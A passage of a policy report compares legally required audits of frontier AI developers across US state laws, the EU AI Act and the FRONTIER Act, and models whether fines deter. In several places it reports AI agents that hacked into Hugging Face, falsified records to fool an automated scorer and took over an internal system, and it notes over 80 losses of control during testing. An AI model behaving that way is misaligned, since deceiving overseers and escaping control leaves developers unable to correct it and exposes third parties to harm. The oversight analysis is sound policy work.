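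Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems within days and could compare its own evidence with OpenAI's. The Australian government's portal may have kept logs of its own breach, but for about three months officials had no reason to look for them, and many organisations delete such logs after a while.

The dates alone don't show when OpenAI found out. If it knew in June, it withheld from a government the fact that the government's own systems had been breached. If it found out only shortly before September, its monitoring had missed the breach for most of the summer, much as it missed the attack on Hugging Face while that was happening. An investigator would need the company's internal alerts to tell which. Legal deadlines for reporting incidents would help only in the first case, because a developer can't report a breach it hasn't noticed.

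## Audits required by law and how they are enforced

A law that requires a company to hire an auditor achieves little if nobody notices when the company doesn't, or when the auditor does a poor job. Laws that require audits of AI developers are too new to have a track record, but the record of three older American schemes is mostly discouraging.

### Bias audits in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144 against employers that use software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An independent auditor must test the software for bias every year, and the employer must post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software. The auditor compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio,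 so an employer can post a low one and keep using the software.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues report that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit. Local Law 144 covers software only if it replaces human judgement or counts for more than any other factor, and each employer decides whether its own software does. So an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, considers itself exempt or doesn't use such software.

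The city mostly waited for complaints, though it could have asked the employers. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department responsible had received only two complaints in two years. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. The staff also made test calls to the city's helpline, and three-quarters never reached the right department.

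Complaints are a poor way to enforce this law because applicants rarely know that software rejected them, especially if the employer didn't tell them it was being used. The fines are also small, at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, though each day of use can count as a separate violation.

### Facebook's privacy assessments

In 2012, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, settled charges that Facebook had misled users about privacy. Under the settlement, an independent professional had to assess Facebook's privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose and paid the assessor, the accounting firm PwC.

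PwC's assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively, even though Facebook had learned in December 2015 that Cambridge Analytica had obtained users' data through the developer of a quiz app. The public learned how much data was involved only in March 2018, from journalists and a former Cambridge Analytica employee.

The assessments missed the problem partly because PwC tested whether Facebook's controls operated as Facebook had described them, relying in part on what managers said. If, for example, one control required staff to review each app before it could collect data, PwC could confirm that the reviews took place without anyone asking what the app's developer did with the data afterwards.

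In 2019, the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion and rewrote the terms. The agency now has to approve the assessor, who must gather evidence independently and may not rely mainly on managers' statements. Most of the new AI laws also have a developer write its own safety framework and then follow it, so an auditor who only checks that the developer followed the framework could repeat PwC's mistake.

### Inspections of financial auditors

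Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect American accounting firms, in response to the Enron and WorldCom frauds. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and read the working papers. They record a serious deficiency when they think the auditor lacked enough evidence for the opinion it signed.

They found such deficiencies in 40% of the audits they reviewed in 2022, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The rate for the four largest firms was 20% in 2024. A deficiency means that the auditor hadn't done enough to know whether the company's accounts were right, so the accounts may still have been correct. The board picks many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

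Even so, these are high rates for a profession with detailed standards, licensing exams and two decades of inspections. AI auditors have none of these, and nobody re-examines their work routinely enough to calculate a rate. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards the government would approve.

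### What the new laws require

California, New York and Illinois each regulate companies that train AI models using more than 10²⁶ calculations and put the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The table compares their laws with the EU's rules and a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Outside audit | Who chooses and pays | Who checks the auditor | Penalty |
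|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Not required | No auditor | No auditor | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Not required | No auditor | No auditor | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Yearly from 2028 | Developer | Apparently nobody | Civil penalties |
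| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | Outside evaluators for the riskiest models, with exceptions | Developer | The Commission can run its own evaluation | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Bill | Yearly; continuous for the largest developers | Developer | Commerce Department, for the largest developers' assessors | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

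None of them gives academics a right to data like the one in the Digital Services Act.

The California and New York laws require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. Neither state requires an independent audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. A developer has to describe how it uses outside evaluators, but one that uses them very little can comply by saying so.

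### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety and assesses the company's internal controls. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes.

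McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes the rules on auditor independence. The auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other apart from the fee, and the fee can't depend on the result. These rules prevent the crudest form of bribery, but a developer that dislikes one year's report can still hire a more lenient auditor the next year, as plants in Gujarat could.

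The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, according to a guide by the technology vendor Carahsoft. It also sends both documents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, who oversee the law but don't specialize in AI auditing.

Lawyers disagree about what the auditor has to check. Skadden and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describe the audit as covering compliance with the whole act. Wilson Sonsini and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describe it as covering only the requirements about the safety framework. If the narrower reading is right, an auditor could approve a company that followed its framework but failed to report its incidents. The state should settle this before the first audits in 2028, preferably by adopting the broader reading, because an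 auditor with access to internal records is well placed to notice an unreported incident.

### Evaluators under the EU Code

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Developers can sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply. Most of the largest developers have signed at least its safety chapter, but Meta refused.

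A signatory must use qualified independent evaluators unless its model is similar to one already known to be safe, or it searches for suitable evaluators and finds none. The second exception makes sense while evaluators are scarce, but it also gives developers an incentive to offer terms that no good evaluator would accept. The Code calls for "appropriate" access, a vague term that Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues tried to define.

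The results go to the European Commission's AI Office, and the public gets a summary at most. To check the results, the Commission can demand documents, require access to the model, including its source code, and evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. No American state law in the table gives a regulator such explicit powers to test a model. The Commission could fine developers for breaking these rules only from August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how it will use its powers.

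### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House in July. The bill provides for a yearly audit and, for the largest companies, continuous assessment.

The yearly audit applies to a developer that, over three years, has spent at least $1 billion on AI and taken in more than $50 million. An auditor checks whether the company has followed its own framework, and can have whatever access to records, staff and systems is reasonably necessary. The developer can require the auditor to read material on its premises and can restrict note-taking. Even Microsoft's inspection room for the copyright case allowed notes, and an auditor without them would struggle to defend a finding that the company disputes.

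Companies with at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years face tougher rules. They must also hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the Department of Commerce. The IVO judges whether the company's safeguards are adequate, as well as whether the company follows its framework. It covers models used only by the company's own staff, and reports at least every six months.

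Several of the terms are much stronger than those OpenAI's assessors accepted in November:

- The developer can use security measures to protect trade secrets, but has no general right to withhold them. OpenAI can refuse to show Apollo Research material that would expose its intellectual property.
- The IVO sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for changes before an official sees it.
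- The report has to describe any important limits on the IVO's access.
- Federal or participating state officials can challenge a redaction. The Commerce Department then has 30 days to decide, and can read the full report.

The government must revoke an IVO's licence if models it has verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. This discourages IVOs from being lenient to please a client, but it may also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness so that they can later point to a warning.

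The bill would let the Commerce Department order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate earlier findings. Of all the provisions in these laws, this is the closest to the unannounced repeat visits in the Gujarat trial. But those visits were frequent and random, while the department could choose never to order an extra assessment, and the bill doesn't require a different organisation to repeat the work.

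The standard the IVO applies is also odd. It counts safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model should bring $200 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $10 trillion. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes. Many people would reject that gamble, and an expert in testing AI systems has no special ability to forecast the benefits or the risk. A list of required safeguards, each with a test, would be easier to audit.

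The developer still chooses its IVO from the licensed ones. The bill bans paying the yearly auditor a fee that depends on the result, but leaves the IVO's conflicts of interest to later regulations. An IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry, which will be hard if its income comes from three or four AI companies. Congress's audit office would report each year on whether IVOs are independent in practice and whether there are enough of them.

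The July version of the bill would have blocked new state requirements on audits, transparency and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a new version that would preserve stronger state laws, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

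Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which improves the prospects for the stronger version. But the bill expires when the current Congress ends in early January, so someone will have to introduce it again. At a debate in Washington on 1 December, a Utah legislator and a privacy advocate both doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

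### California's new rules for auditors

California has started regulating auditors before requiring audits. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that they don't require developers to get an audit, although CBS News covered them under the headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

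Under AB 1405, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law has to register with the state from 2029. Auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years. They can't assign an audit to anyone who was responsible for its subject at the audited company within the past year, and they can't review their own earlier work. If similar rules applied to voluntary assessments, Goodfire could not later audit the training it is helping OpenAI correct.

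SB 813 adds a voluntary credential for organisations that meet a higher standard. A developer that hires an auditor may reduce its legal liability if its AI harms someone. This could persuade more companies to accept audits, but it also makes lenient auditors more valuable to them, because an audit would provide some legal protection as well as a report.

Newsom ordered officials on 18 September to speed up parts of both laws by about a year. The order also raised the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier companies, which would turn the voluntary embedded assessments into a legal duty. California already requires one kind of AI audit. Under SB 1119, another law from September, operators of companion chatbots must get independent child safety audits, as Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* explains.

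### Why nobody had to report the Hugging Face attack

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. The law had been in force for more than six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. But Goyal and colleagues write that the attack did not trigger this duty, because the law defines such incidents narrowly.

The definition covers four situations. Two of them, tampering with a model's weights and loss of control over a model, count only if someone dies or is injured. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Nothing known about the attack comes close to any of these.

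The fourth part of the definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, except in tests designed to produce such deception. This is the only part that might have applied. The agents falsified records, and ExploitGym tested hacking, not deception. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and that this did not make a catastrophe more likely. Goyal and colleagues are probably right about how most lawyers would read the law, but a determined regulator could have argued that this part applied.

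The FRONTIER Act's definition is broader because it includes any loss of control, with or without injury. A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe it had occurred.

The bill's reporting deadline could have made a difference in July. OpenAI's staff discovered the takeover of an internal system on 5 July. If that counted as loss of control, a report would have been due by 8 July, three days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. The deadline would depend on what the company knew, even though OpenAI's senior incident staff didn't grasp what was happening at the time. Officials might still have received the report and done nothing. And the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so OpenAI might have argued that a system it had repaired within two days was never out of its control.

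### California sues OpenAI

California could not point to a breach of SB 53, but it could still use older laws. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and for creating a public nuisance. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because the company had used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous.

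Bonta also said that the attack was one of 80 known incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the number comes from OpenAI, which told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The office had subpoenaed the company in October. These were OpenAI's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Still, a company rarely volunteers such a total to the public, and an evaluator working under contract may not be free to publish it.

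The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once, each of the two OpenAI entities in the suit would owe $200,000, a trivial amount for the company. The total could be far larger if the court counted every person who relied on a misleading statement. The state's other demands are more threatening. It wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct and a judge to order changes in how the company works.

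OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit singles out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). This point has some merit, since Anthropic, Google and Meta have also had incidents. The spokesman also pointed to the independent report on the attack. But OpenAI had excluded its safeguards from that investigation, so the report can't be used to rebut the charge that they were inadequate.

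The suit may matter more for the evidence it produces than for any penalty. Bonta says nobody knows the full extent of the violations because OpenAI has not been transparent. If the case goes forward, the state can demand the alerts and staff messages from June and July that the outside investigators never saw. No court has ruled on any of the claims, and a settlement could end the case before the public learns much.

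### Does a $1 million fine deter?

A company that cares only about money will break a rule when obeying it costs more than it expects to lose by breaking it. If *C* is the cost of complying, *p* the chance that the authorities catch the company, *F* the fine and *L* its other losses when they do, it will obey when

*C* < *p* × (*F* + *L*).

New York's RAISE Act provides two of the numbers for an example: a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation, and a revenue threshold of $500 million. The others are assumptions chosen for illustration:

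- A developer with revenue just above $500 million has promised in its framework to monitor its internal agents around the clock.
- Keeping the promise costs $2 million a year.
- If the developer quietly cuts the night shift, there is a 10% chance that the state finds out within the year.
- The state then imposes the maximum fine, and the developer loses nothing else.

If a developer saves $2 million by breaking its promise and has a 10% chance of being caught and fined $1 million, the expected fine is $100,000. The developer comes out $1.9 million ahead on average. Even if the state were certain to catch it, the fine would be only half of what it saved. At a 10% chance of detection, the fine would have to reach $20 million, or 4% of the company's revenue, for the fine alone to deter the developer.

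The same fine works well for duties that anyone can see. New York would notice immediately if a developer published no framework, and writing one costs much less than $1 million. The law will therefore probably get frameworks published, but do much less to make developers follow them. Local Law 144 failed even to get documents published, but it was unclear which employers that law covered, whereas frontier developers are so few that New York can easily list them.

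A developer that disobeys may also lose customers, scare investors or be sued. In the example, the developer would obey if it expected the resulting losses to exceed $19 million, or 3.8% of its revenue. That seems plausible for a company that sells to banks and hospitals, but less so for one whose users hardly follow news about AI.

A higher chance of detection makes both the fine and the other losses more effective. If a good audit raised that chance from 10% to 50%, other losses of $3 million would be enough. By Brundage and colleagues' rough estimates, an audit with limited assurance would cost a company at the threshold only about 0.1% of its revenue. But an auditor who only tests a model and interviews a few people might never learn about the night shift. That would require staffing records and monitoring logs, which come only with a more expensive audit.

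Employees are a cheaper source of information, since the staff who lost their night shifts would know about the broken promise. Illinois requires developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel, give the employee who made the report monthly updates, and send summaries to the directors every quarter. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. It doesn't require audits either, so 10% may be too high a guess for New York.

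Deterring larger companies takes larger fines. Suppose a developer with $5 billion in revenue breaks the same kind of promise for 100 days, with the same 10% chance of detection and the maximum penalty each time. The expected fine is still $100,000 under the RAISE Act if the state treats this as one violation, compared with $10 million under the FRONTIER Act, which counts each day separately, and $15 million under the EU's 3% limit. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, so the true figures would be lower, but only the federal and EU penalties are large enough to matter to such a company.

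### The case for light penalties

One good reason not to simply multiply the fines is that developers write the frameworks they have to follow. If breaking a promise carried a $100 million fine, a developer's lawyers would replace a promise to monitor agents around the clock with a promise of "appropriate monitoring". Smaller fines let developers make specific promises without risking the whole business. The FRONTIER Act would limit this problem by having the government set minimum requirements for frameworks. Without such minimums, California and New York have more reason to keep fines modest.

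Heavy penalties can also discourage honest reporting. OpenAI told California about more than 80 incidents, and a few weeks later the number appeared in a lawsuit against it. Other developers may decide to count fewer things as incidents or search less carefully for them. The best solution is to punish concealment much more than the failure itself. For example, a developer might pay nothing if it reports a broken monitor within three days, but pay for every day if it hides the failure for three months. The FRONTIER Act's daily penalties could work this way for missed reports, but its penalties for breaking a framework also grow daily, whether or not the company admits the violation.

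A third reason is that there is no agreement on what an AI audit should measure. Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade association, made this point at the December debate Keith reported, and suggested relying on standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. It would be unfair to fine a company millions because two competent auditors used different tests.

Cost is a weaker argument against requiring audits, at least for frontier developers, because a company that has spent $1 billion on AI can afford one. Schruers's association estimates that replacing state AI laws with a national rule would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that this figure depends on the association's assumptions about how quickly people would adopt AI. The estimate also covers every kind of state AI law, not only those that require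 audits.

### Voluntary standards

Some AI industry leaders favour self-regulation, while others support mandatory audits. In September 2026, leaders of top AI companies met President Trump and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. But CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a senior OpenAI executive has endorsed mandatory outside reviews. Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena (2026), for *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that both large developers and safety advocates support third-party auditing.

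The best argument for voluntary standards is that they can change quickly. Engineers can revise a technical standard every few months, and companies can try out different versions. OpenAI improved its terms for outside assessors within a few months in 2026, while Illinois won't require an audit until 2028. A legislature that had fixed the rules in early 2025 would probably have focused on testing models before release and missed the risk from AI agents used inside the companies.

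But voluntary standards don't cover companies that decline to join, which are likely to include some of the least careful. Such standards also let developers choose and pay their own auditors. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator in the debate, said his colleagues were still working out how to prevent that conflict of interest without expanding government. A state could charge developers a fee to finance a common fund like Gujarat's, and let an existing agency choose the auditors.

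Voluntary standards are more useful as a supplement to the law. The Illinois act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but these hardly exist yet for frontier AI. Developers and evaluators have about a year to write some before the audits begin. If they don't, each auditor will have to decide what the phrase means while working for a client who would prefer a lenient interpretation.
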